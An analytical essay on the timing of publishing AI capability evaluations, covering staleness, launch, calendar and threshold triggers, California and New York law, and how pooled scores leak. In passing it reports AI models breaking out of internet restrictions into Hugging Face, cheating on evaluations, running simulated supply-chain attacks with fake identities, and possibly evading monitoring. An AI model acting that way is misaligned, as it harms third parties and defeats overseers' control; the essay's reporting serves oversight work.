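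METR needed harder tasks for that. It published an update with much longer ones on 20 November, six and a half months after the notice. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Building a new test can easily take longer than the period for which a finished result is held back.

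Progress also came in a jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares models on ECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored about 153, and Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored about 161. A gain of that size had previously taken around six months, or 8.6 months by a second calculation based on the slope of the trend.

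On 6 April, someone who relied on the Opus 4.6 result had information only two months old, and the formula gives a factor of 1.41 for that delay. If time horizons jumped by as much as ECI did, the real factor was between 2.8 and 4.4. The size of the jump is very uncertain, because the blogger read the scores off a graph by eye and suspects the reading may be inaccurate. The estimated speedup also falls from 4.28 times to 1.86 times if the new trend starts one model earlier, at Opus 4.5.

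If progress comes in jumps, most delays do very little harm and a few do a lot. The evaluator can often tell which delays would be harmful, because it has seen the results and knows how far above the trend they are.

The delay for Mythos Preview did less harm than the two dates suggest, because Anthropic announced the model and published its system card on 7 April. For the next 31 days, the public knew about the powerful new model and lacked only METR's independent figure.

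### Missed decisions

Delaying a result can do harm in two ways. The public may be wrong for a while about what AI can do, which does gradual harm that mostly stops when the result comes out. Someone may also make a decision without evidence that already exists. In that case, the delay does no harm until the decision deadline, when all the harm happens at once.

Suppose the government office drafting rules in April finishes on the 20th. It can use a simple result that arrives on the 19th almost as well as one that arrived in March, but a result that arrives on the 21st is no more use for that draft than one that arrives in June. An evaluator who wants to help the office should find out the deadline, because cutting two weeks from a three-month delay would achieve nothing if the result still arrived too late.

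The deadlines for some of the main decisions are quite different:

- **Launching a model.** The developer needs the result before customers get access. It can still act later by withdrawing the model, which stops outside misuse as long as nobody has a copy of the weights.
- **Wide internal use.** This often comes before launch, so a result that arrives on launch day is too late. METR has recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before staff start using a model widely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) complains that outside testing has mostly happened just before deployment and through external interfaces, so evaluators have had little view of risks inside the companies. Its main example is the OpenAI models that got round internet restrictions during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.
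- **Patching exposed systems.** The people who run the software need to fix it before attackers get a model that can break in. Nobody knows that date in advance, but it may be close. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models' success at writing a working attack for a known flaw, in one attempt, rose from under 10% to almost 30% during 2025.
- **A legislative vote.** The date is usually public, and legislators may not return to the subject for years.

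Elections also have fixed dates, and METR's report on Anthropic came out two days after the US midterms, when they dominated the news cycle, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR had finished its work at the company only a week earlier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so it would have had to cut the assessment short to publish before the vote. Publishing earlier seems unlikely to have changed many votes.

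### A picture that is wrong for a time

Even when nobody faces a deadline, people who see only released models can misjudge how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have argued that Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the pace of progress hadn't otherwise changed. He thinks the internal models rule this out. They raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration by a fairly small amount, from 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

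An old result can also make models look worse than they are. People who last read about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating might assume that OpenAI's models still cheat often. But a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in only 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios when the startup Gray Swan tested it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Sol's result came from a different test, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Cheating is also still a problem, since Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases on the Gray Swan test.

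At least one developer has decided that a mistaken public view of AI capabilities is worse than a leak to competitors. OpenAI published its internal measurements of perplexity, which show how well its models predict text before any further training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the concern was "outweighed by the urgency of establishing shared safety measures across the industry", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

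### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Getting evidence to someone before a deadline helps only if they use it. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for signs of such use in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.

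A company's response to a finding counted only if it was a specific measure in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had publicly credited it to the finding. Of the 179 findings that met the paper's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no such response. Policymakers visibly took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

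Taken at face value, this makes speed look less valuable. If about one serious finding in seven leads to a visible fix, an evaluator has to release about seven findings early to get one fix sooner. Governments so rarely take binding action that releasing a result earlier would hardly ever have led to it.

The true response rate is probably higher than 14%, because companies have little reason to credit outsiders. A developer that quietly fixes a problem after reading an evaluator's draft, or shifts staff towards safety in general, counts as not having responded. OpenAI says that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up after it responded to the Hugging Face incident. The Belfer Center totals also combine findings that came out quickly with findings that came out late. Companies may have ignored some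 of the late ones because the model had already launched. If so, releasing findings quickly would matter more than the totals suggest.

For now, the study supports requiring companies to respond more strongly than it supports publishing a few weeks sooner. It offers little evidence about the value of correcting the public's understanding of AI capabilities, which doesn't depend on any company changing its model.

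### The case for waiting

The most common reason to wait is that the result may be wrong. METR (2026) found a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated recent time horizons, and fixing it cut them by up to 20%. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214 when METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

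The staleness formula converts these errors into equivalent months of delay. At a four-month doubling time, a figure that is 25% too high (the error that a 20% cut corrects) is as inaccurate as one that is 1.3 months old. GPT-5's error was equivalent to about 2.5 months of delay, and an error of a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to nearly five. Waiting is worthwhile when it removes more error than it adds, and a two-week check adds only about 8%.

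Publishing before a correction was clearly better in one METR case, but waiting might have been better in another. METR published its GPT-5 figure in August 2025. Holding it until the January revision would have spared readers an error of a factor of 1.55, but the figure would have been nearly six months old and out of date by a factor of about 2.7. In the second case, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake on 3 March. Waiting those 11 days would have left the result 6% out of date and might have avoided an error of up to 25%, though METR didn't know in February that there was a mistake.

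Waiting also doesn't fix anything unless somebody uses the time. The factor of 2.3 will remain possible until somebody better measures how long the tasks take people, however long METR withholds its scores. Outsiders can help with this kind of problem, but usually only after publication. Both ErnestScribbler and Fithian worked from METR's results on models that were already public.

Safeguards are a better reason to wait when the finding would help an attacker. METR compares dangerous capabilities to newly discovered software flaws, which responsible researchers don't announce immediately. The comparison justifies a delay until the fix is ready, so it applies best when someone is working on a fix and can say when it will be done. It can't explain much of the Mythos Preview delay, because Anthropic had already restricted access to the model and a time horizon would have given an attacker nothing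 to use. Measurement problems seem a more likely cause, given the notice METR added to the chart on the same day as the result.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in is the best example of the danger of hurrying. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had two days inside OpenAI, and eventually had six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three later said that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. More time would very likely have made the report better. But they needed that time to investigate, so an evaluator that has finished investigating can't use the same argument to delay releasing its findings.

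People also use worse estimates while they wait for a good one. In the month between the Mythos Preview announcement and METR's update, anyone who wanted to know how big the jump was could read a blogger's estimate, made by eye from a graph. METR could have published a rough range with a warning, as it later did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a very wide range would probably have been more useful than the blogger's estimate.

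## What sets the date: a launch, a calendar or a threshold

Evaluators and developers usually wait for a trigger before publishing a result, and rarely choose a date because somebody needs the result that day. With a launch trigger, they publish when customers get the model. With a calendar trigger, a report is due on a set date or at a set interval, whatever the company has been doing. With a threshold trigger, a report is due when a model turns out to have an ability named beforehand, such as breaking into well-defended computers without help.

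The table shows when the public would first hear about the model that the evaluator tested in March. It assumes that the developer finished training the model in January, let staff use it from 10 February and launched it on 15 June, and that the tests showed on 20 March that it had crossed a threshold. The calendar row assumes reports on 1 March and 1 September, each covering events up to 30 days earlier, and the threshold row assumes a 30-day deadline.

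| Trigger | Public first hears | Days after internal use began | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 15 June | 125 | Internal use before the launch, and models that never launch |
| Calendar | 1 September | 203 | Models that enter use just after the cut-off, until the next report |
| Threshold | 19 April | 68 | Models that stay below the threshold or that nobody tests |

The calendar does worst here because staff started using the model 11 days after the 30 January cut-off. If they had started by the cut-off, the 1 March report would have covered the model, and the calendar would have been the fastest of the three.

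### Testing before a launch

An outside evaluator can publish results on launch day only if it had access to test the model in the days or weeks before.

This worked about as well as it can with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the public had an outside assessment before the model was widely available. METR published its findings on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI announced the model, when most customers couldn't use it yet. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had shown the US government what the models could do, and the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that general availability would follow "in the coming weeks".

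That assessment was useful even though METR didn't trust any of its three time-horizon estimates. METR used benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It also concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

But METR doubts that this kind of testing can answer some of the most important questions. If a later model seems to misbehave less, it may be safer or may have learned to evade monitoring, and METR thinks that telling the difference requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR now proposes studies that don't have to be timed to a launch. They would examine a developer's internal incidents, whether its internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

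Governments also test models before launch. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US government's AI institute in August 2024, the institute announced that it would receive major new models before and after their release. It didn't announce a deadline for publishing its findings.

The UK institute, AISI, has published some of its findings after the model's launch. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. AISI published its finding 25 days later, on 28 September, that in simulations Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra with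 OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In April, AISI had published its results for GPT-5.5. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos.

The 25 days did less harm than they might have, because part of the finding was already public. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's system card described independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. The launch announcement left these tests out and instead said that Astra had never gone beyond its authorized target, while Sol had done so 48% of the time. Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought Astra was much better behaved than the outside testers had found.

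A general weakness of publishing at launch is that the findings come out when the developer is trying hardest to sell the model, and the documents may not be ready. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests, warning that seeing no failures in them doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI may just have been responding to readers' questions, but some buyers had already made their decisions by then.

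A launch trigger also can't cover a model that never launches. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It still plans to start training its next one in January. If outsiders learned about Anthropic's models only from launches, a pause meant to improve safety would also leave them less informed.

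### Anthropic's risk reports

The risk reports that Anthropic began publishing in February 2026 follow a calendar. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of safety rules, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every model that is public on its coverage date, which is no more than 30 days before publication.

The report must include an internal model in use on the coverage date only if, by publication, Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. The relevant risks are from automated research and from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to something important works against what people want. The exception is any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which the report must always include.

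Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August came out on the 14th and covers events to 15 July, so the company used all 30 days. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. The report still disclosed results that no launch would have prompted. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model. On a general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

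The report also contained an embarrassing admission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards that ended in April 2026. The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report. A regular report gives a company an occasion to admit this kind of problem, though in this case the public learned of it about four months after it ended.

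How long a new internal model can stay out of sight depends on two numbers. If reports come out every *P* months and each has a cut-off *L* months before publication, the time from first internal use to disclosure is

between *L* and *P* + *L* months, and *P*/2 + *L* on average,

provided that models enter use at random times. With Anthropic's longest interval and lag (*P* = 6 and *L* = 1), that is between one and seven months, with an average of four. With reports every three months the average is two and a half. At a four-month doubling time, information that is seven months old is out of date by a factor of about 3.4.

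Anthropic's policy also requires updates between reports, which should shorten the longest waits. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of these two kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. However, the policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

More frequent reports can also lead to rushed work. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. It said the delay had let staff get better performance out of the models, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing (Anthropic, 2026).

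Outside review adds another delay. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which was more capable than any model the report covered. The delay also helped METR, because evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 had accumulated since its release. This allowed METR to agree that the risk from automated research was very low, despite its criticism of the report.

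### What a fixed date hides, and how to get round it

If a company publishes a report only when it has found something alarming, rivals can infer from a new report that it has found something, even if the text is redacted. A calendar trigger, such as a publicly known due date of 15 August, prevents this leak because rivals can learn only from what the company left in the report. It also spares staff from deciding whether a result is important enough to announce.

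Anthropic's schedule gives only part of this protection, because the company can publish at any time in a three-month window. The first two reports under the current policy came out in February and August, about as far apart as the rules allow. If the next one appears after only three months, people will wonder why, and they would have less reason to if the date were fixed.

A known cut-off also makes it easier to avoid disclosure. Suppose a model is ready for staff on 12 July and the cut-off is 15 July. By waiting until the 16th, the developer loses four days of use and may keep the model out of the reports for another six months. If the model is ready in April, waiting would mean going without a better research tool for three months, which a company in a race is unlikely to accept. So the temptation to wait is strongest in the last week or two before the cut-off.

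The developer could also leave the model in use and delay judging whether it poses significantly greater risks. If it schedules its most demanding tests for September, it will have determined little about those risks by August. Outsiders would struggle to spot this, because a developer could have many innocent reasons to run a test in September.

An Anthropic rule limits the benefit of such timing. Each report must look back at decisions made between reports to use important internal models, so avoiding the cut-off only delays disclosure. A stronger measure would be to let an outsider choose the cut-off afterwards, say at random from the previous 60 days, so that the developer couldn't plan around it. There is no sign that Anthropic timed anything this way in August, and it disclosed Model 2 when it had no product to promote.

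A company can also change a voluntary calendar, so outsiders can't plan around its dates. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Most of the revisions look like ordinary maintenance, but the changes listed in the August report include coverage dates, and version 3.4 took effect a week before that report's cut-off.

### Thresholds

When a threshold sets the date, a warning can come when the danger appears, which may be long before a launch. OpenAI did something like this with Astra when it said on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). In tests that OpenAI later described, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also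 combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold and said so two days before the rollout.

People who run important systems had 27 days' notice that such a model was coming. OpenAI's rivals had the same notice, and they learned roughly how capable Astra was before they could test it. They could also guess that OpenAI was preparing to launch it, since the company had little other reason to mention it by name.

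Any honest notice that a developer has crossed a capability threshold reveals this to rivals, who may have thought it only 5% likely and will now be nearly certain. The developer can withhold its method and exact score, but readers will know the score is at least as high as the threshold. A 30-day deadline for the notice helps a little by hiding the exact day of the crossing.

Setting the threshold higher, as Shevlane and colleagues suggest, makes notices rarer, but rivals learn more from each one. A lower threshold produces many unsurprising notices, which are less useful to rivals, but a government official might stop reading them.

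If a developer reliably reports crossings, people can also infer from its silence that it hasn't found one, whereas they can infer very little from silence between two scheduled reports. Silence is only useful in this way if the developer tests its models often. In the example, staff used the model for 38 days before anyone knew it had crossed the threshold.

It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It didn't rely on that judgement alone, because it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing a new model with an old one is usually easier than deciding whether the new one can replace a research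 team, so the comparison is probably a more reliable trigger.

Under the July policy, a model crosses the research threshold if it could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. "Doubles" means that one year brings as much progress as two years at the earlier rate. For example, a measure that used to grow 9-fold each year would now have to grow 81-fold.

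Anthropic is close enough to this threshold for small errors to matter. Measures of speedup aren't interchangeable, but at METR's figure of 1.97, the choice of method could easily decide whether a company has to announce anything. A developer that would rather not announce can pick a method that gives 1.9 without saying anything false.

A company can also redefine the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May, saying the change would track the threat better. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a line in a harmless way, the developer will change the line or find some way to ignore the crossing. He also expects the developer to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the line, whatever the wording. If he is right, thresholds will be a reasonable guide to how companies respond to danger, but they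 won't be much help in predicting when companies publish.

### What California and New York require

Two American states have put all three triggers into law, along with deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

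| When | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | A public report on the model, before or at deployment. The largest developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | A similar public report |
| Periodically | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule | A confidential quarterly summary of risks from internal use |
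| After an incident | A report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A report to the state within 72 hours |

Both laws address thresholds through the safety framework they require large developers to publish. In California, the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. But the developer doesn't have to tell the public on the day a model crosses one of its thresholds.

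The incident rules don't fill this gap, because a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is not an incident. Under SB 53, an incident usually involves actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

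Under the Californian law, the developer in the example would send the state a summary by about May that covered its assessment of the model's internal use. The public would get nothing until the launch report in June. If the developer cancelled the launch, it would not have to publish a report on the model.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report won't make capability results public, because it doesn't cover the summaries about internal use. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or public safety. For instance, it could give the number of models that deceived their developers in a year, but not the names of the companies that built them.

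The laws also let developers decide how demanding their frameworks are. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that the company wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal models. Its voluntary policy is more demanding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for legal requirements that do cover internal models. He also wants the government to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

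### What to disclose about an internal model

Neither state specifies what a summary about internal use should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to do so. They focus on models that do "privileged" work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important infrastructure. They include models that are also on sale, because a released model can do as much damage inside the company as a secret one.

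They propose disclosures about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, and pick out four questions that they think bring large benefits at little risk to the company:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- Broadly, how do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

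Only the second question requires a capability result. The developer in the example could answer it with "completes software tasks about twice as long", which reveals the level but not the method. A rival would learn much less about the model from the other answers, though precise details of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators.

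They are more cautious about publishing the share of its computing power that a company devotes to internal models. A sudden rise would suggest that the company was automating its research, and competitors might respond by speeding up their own. They propose publishing a simplified figure or, if even that could encourage a race, sharing the number only in confidence.

They propose that a company report whenever its use of internal models changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They prefer a separate report to a section in the system card, since a card can leave out internal work that didn't contribute to the model being launched. If starting to use the new model on 10 February counted as a significant change, the public would hear about it then, about four months before the launch, and another report would be due by 11 May.

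They acknowledge that "significant" is the weak point. One proposal they discuss would require an update whenever something invalidates the company's published argument that its internal use is safe. The report's length would depend on how much had changed, so the report for a quiet quarter might be only a page. But important changes could be frequent, and a company that had to report each one might rush the reports or describe the changes as minor.

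Anthropic has said it will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, which could make the timing easier. An evaluator with access from the first day might barely finish a standard set of tests in that time, but would have no time to spare if anything broke.

Outsiders would also need a way to check the reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have weak incentives to mislead, partly because a false statement stays on the record. That seems a little optimistic given METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report. METR could make that criticism only because Anthropic had let it see the internal data.

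## What a pooled figure hides and what it still reveals

Contributors and well-informed readers can often infer something about individual companies' results from a pooled figure, sometimes even one company's exact score. If pooling did hide whose result was whose, developers might let an evaluator publish months earlier.

Suppose four developers each give an evaluator the time horizon of their best model, whether or not they have released it. Developer A's model has a horizon of 10 hours, B's has 12, C's has 16 and D's has 30. Everyone knows which four companies took part, but only the evaluator sees all the scores.

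### Working backwards from a mean

If the evaluator publishes the mean, 17 hours, anyone can multiply it by four to get the total, 68 hours. Readers can infer very little about any one company from the total alone, but they can infer more by looking at released models, since a developer's best model is at least as good as the best one it sells. If A, B and C sell models with horizons of 8, 10 and 12 hours, the horizon of D's best model can't exceed 68 − 8 − 10 − 12 = 38 hours.

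Contributors can do better still, because each can subtract its own score from the total.

| Developer | Own score (hours) | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 19.3 |
| B | 12 | 18.7 |
| C | 16 | 17.3 |
| D | 30 | 12.7 |

A learns that at least one rival has reached 19.3 hours, nearly twice its own score. D learns that its rivals' average is less than half its own score. If D also uses the released models as a guide, it can be certain that it leads, because no rival could have more than 20 hours.

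Now suppose B and C launch their models, which makes their scores of 12 and 16 public. A can calculate D's score as 68 − 10 − 12 − 16 = 30, and D can calculate A's in the same way. Everybody else learns only that A's and D's scores add up to 40.

In general, if *n* contributors have a mean score of *m*, the score of contributor *j* is

*x*ⱼ = *nm* − (the sum of the other *n* − 1 scores).

Any *n* − 1 contributors can together recover the last one's score from a mean. An outsider who knows all their scores can do it without their cooperation. sdctools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for statistical offices, gives the example of a financial adviser who works for three of the four mining companies in a region and can work out the fourth one's turnover. Similarly, if four AI developers pooled their results, an investor who had seen three of them could work out the fourth.

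Keeping the number of contributors secret makes it harder for A to recover D's exact score, because A wouldn't know whether that score was the only one missing. But it hardly affects A's estimate of its rivals' average, which would be 20.5 hours if there were two rivals and 18.8 if there were four.

The evaluator could publish the median instead, which is 14 hours. This would protect D's score much better, but only because the median would still be 14 hours if D's model could manage 300, and a government would want to know about a model like that.

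### The highest score, or a count

The maximum, 30 hours, is probably the most useful figure for a government, since it shows what the best model anywhere can do. It is also D's score with the name removed. If it is published, everyone learns how far the frontier has moved, D learns that it leads, and the other three learn exactly how far behind they are.

Even the top scorer's name is not very safe, because if A, B and C all deny that the score is theirs, only D is left. If most people in the industry already think D is ahead, they will assume the 30 hours is D's without asking anyone.

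The evaluator could also publish how many developers have passed a certain line. With the line at 15 hours, the count is 2. C, at 16 hours, and D then each know that exactly one rival is also above the line. A and B each know that two of their three rivals are above it. Nobody learns that D is far ahead of C.

A count protects contributors best when it is near the middle of its range. A count of 4 or 0 would reveal whether each named developer had passed 15 hours, because either all of them had or none had. If the threshold is 20 hours, the count is 1, and D knows that no other developer passed it.

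Publishing counts for several lines reveals much more than publishing one. Lines at 11, 15 and 20 hours give counts of 3, 2 and 1, so readers can tell that one developer is at or below 11, one between 11 and 15, one between 15 and 20, and one above 20. The evaluator should also choose its lines before it sees the scores. If it picks an odd number like 29 hours after seeing them, readers will suspect that a developer has just passed it.

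### Rounding and wide bands

Rounding a mean protects the individual scores surprisingly well, because anyone who works backwards to one score multiplies the rounding error by the number of contributors. Suppose again that A knows B's and C's scores and wants D's. With four contributors, the error in A's estimate of D's score is four times the rounding error in the mean.

| Published mean | Range for the true total | A's range for D's score |
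|---|---|---|
| 17 exactly | 68 | 30 |
| 17, to the nearest hour | 66 to 70 | 28 to 32 |
| 15, to the nearest 5 hours | 50 to 70 | 12 to 32 |

Rounding the mean to the nearest *w* hours leaves a range of *n* × *w* hours for the missing score. A can still narrow that range if it knows something else about D, such as the horizon of the best model that D sells.

Rounding hides much less when the pooled figure is a maximum, because nothing multiplies the rounding error. If an evaluator rounds to the nearest 5 hours, a published maximum of 30 means the true value is between 27.5 and 32.5. An evaluator that wants to hide more needs wide bands, such as 12 to 24 hours and 24 to 48 hours. A reader who sees "24 to 48 hours" and assumes the lower end will be too low by a factor of two at most. If time horizons double every four months, an exact figure published four months late is also too low by a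 factor of two. So when each is published, the band is at least as accurate as the late exact figure, and readers get it four months sooner. Developers that object to an exact figure before launch might well accept the band.

Bands leak information when a score crosses an edge. If the evaluator reports every month and the band changes from "12 to 24 hours" to "24 to 48 hours", readers know the best score has only just passed 24 hours. With steady growth at the same rate, that score would be between 24 and 28.5 hours.

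### When the evaluator publishes again

Suppose the evaluator repeats the exercise three months later and the mean rises from 17 to 20 hours. If only one contributor's score changed, that score rose by 4 × (20 − 17) = 12 hours. The means alone don't show whose score changed, but readers may know from the news that only D has finished training a new model. Anyone who had already worked out D's earlier score of 30 hours would then know that the new model reached 42 hours.

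Rounding both means to the nearest hour also helps, because the rise could then be anything from 8 to 16 hours. If all four scores have changed, readers learn only that they rose by 12 hours in total. An evaluator could therefore wait to publish again until at least two or three developers have new results, though some of the results would get older in the meantime.

Changes in membership can reveal more than changes in scores. If D leaves and the others' scores stay the same, the mean falls to 12.7 and the total falls from 68 to 38, so anyone who read both reports can work out that D had 30 hours. Readers can calculate a newcomer's score the same way. If a fifth developer joins and raises the mean from 17 to 19, it must have scored 5 × 19 − 68 = 27 hours. A developer that quits a voluntary pool to protect its secrets may therefore reveal its last score.

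Readers can also subtract one figure from another within a single report. If the evaluator publishes a mean for all four developers and another for the three American ones, readers can work out the fourth developer's score. Statistical offices often face this problem. In an example from sdctools, an office publishes the total production of an industry, €56,600 million, and the figures for two of its three branches, €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Withholding the third branch's figure doesn't keep it secret, because anyone can work out that it is €998 million. The office has to withhold a second branch's figure as well.

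### What statistical offices check before they publish

Statistical offices have tests for deciding whether a total is safe to publish. The table applies the three most common to the four developers, whose total is 68 hours. The offices choose the cut-offs. The 80% and 25% used here for the last two tests come from an example in the handbook.

| Test | The total is unsafe if | Result for the four developers |
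|---|---|---|
| Minimum contributors | Fewer than a set number contribute, usually 3 | Safe, with 4 |
| Dominance | The largest few (here two) make up more than *k*% of the total | Safe at *k* = 80, because C and D make up 68% |
| *p*% rule | The total minus the two largest scores is less than *p*% of the largest | Safe at *p* = 25, because 22 hours is 73% of 30 |

The minimum is usually three contributors because, with only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's. The other two tests check whether a contributor could closely estimate another's figure. The second-largest contributor, here C, can best estimate the largest score. C subtracts its own 16 hours from the total of 68 and learns that D has at most 52, but that is 73% above D's actual figure, so it isn't much use as an estimate.

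The pool passes all three tests, but the tests assume that C knows nothing about A and B. sdctools also describes a version that allows for prior knowledge. Suppose C can guess A and B's combined 22 hours to within 20%, which is 4.4 hours. C can then estimate D's score to within 4.4 hours, or 15%, and the pool fails the 25% test. The pool would pass only if C's guess were off by at least about 34%. AI developers follow each other's products closely, so rivals could probably guess better than that.

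These rules work badly when one contributor is far ahead. If D had 300 hours, the 22 hours from A and B would be only 7% of D's score, and the evaluator would have to withhold the mean. Governments would miss the result they most needed, and people who knew the rules could still guess why it was withheld. A maximum fails the tests whatever the scores are, because it comes from one contributor.

Some of the statistical offices' other practices would also work well for AI evaluations. The offices count several branches of a company as one contributor, so a developer that submitted three models should also count once. A contributor can sign a waiver that allows publication despite the risk of disclosure. In foreign-trade statistics, offices apply special protection only to companies that ask for it, and there have been few serious complaints. An AI evaluator could do the same, since a developer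 with an ordinary score may not care who sees it. But if only the top-scoring developer asks for protection, the request will reveal which developer it is.

### Antitrust limits on sharing

Developers that pool results also have to think about antitrust law. Authorities worry that competitors will use shared data to avoid competing, for instance by all raising their prices.

For years, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said they would almost never challenge written surveys of health-care prices and wages that met the conditions in their *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996). A third party had to manage the survey, and the data had to be "more than 3 months old". Each statistic needed at least five contributors, none of which could account for more than 25% of it "on a weighted basis". The results also couldn't let recipients identify any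 contributor's prices or pay. Exchanges that didn't meet these conditions weren't automatically illegal, and the agencies weighed their harms and benefits.

The pool of four developers fails because it needs at least five. It is less clear how the 25% limit would apply to capability scores. In a plain mean of five developers, each has a weight of 20% regardless of its score, which would pass. But D accounts for 44% of the total hours. To bring that share below 25%, the pool would need eight developers besides D, with the same average score as A, B and C.

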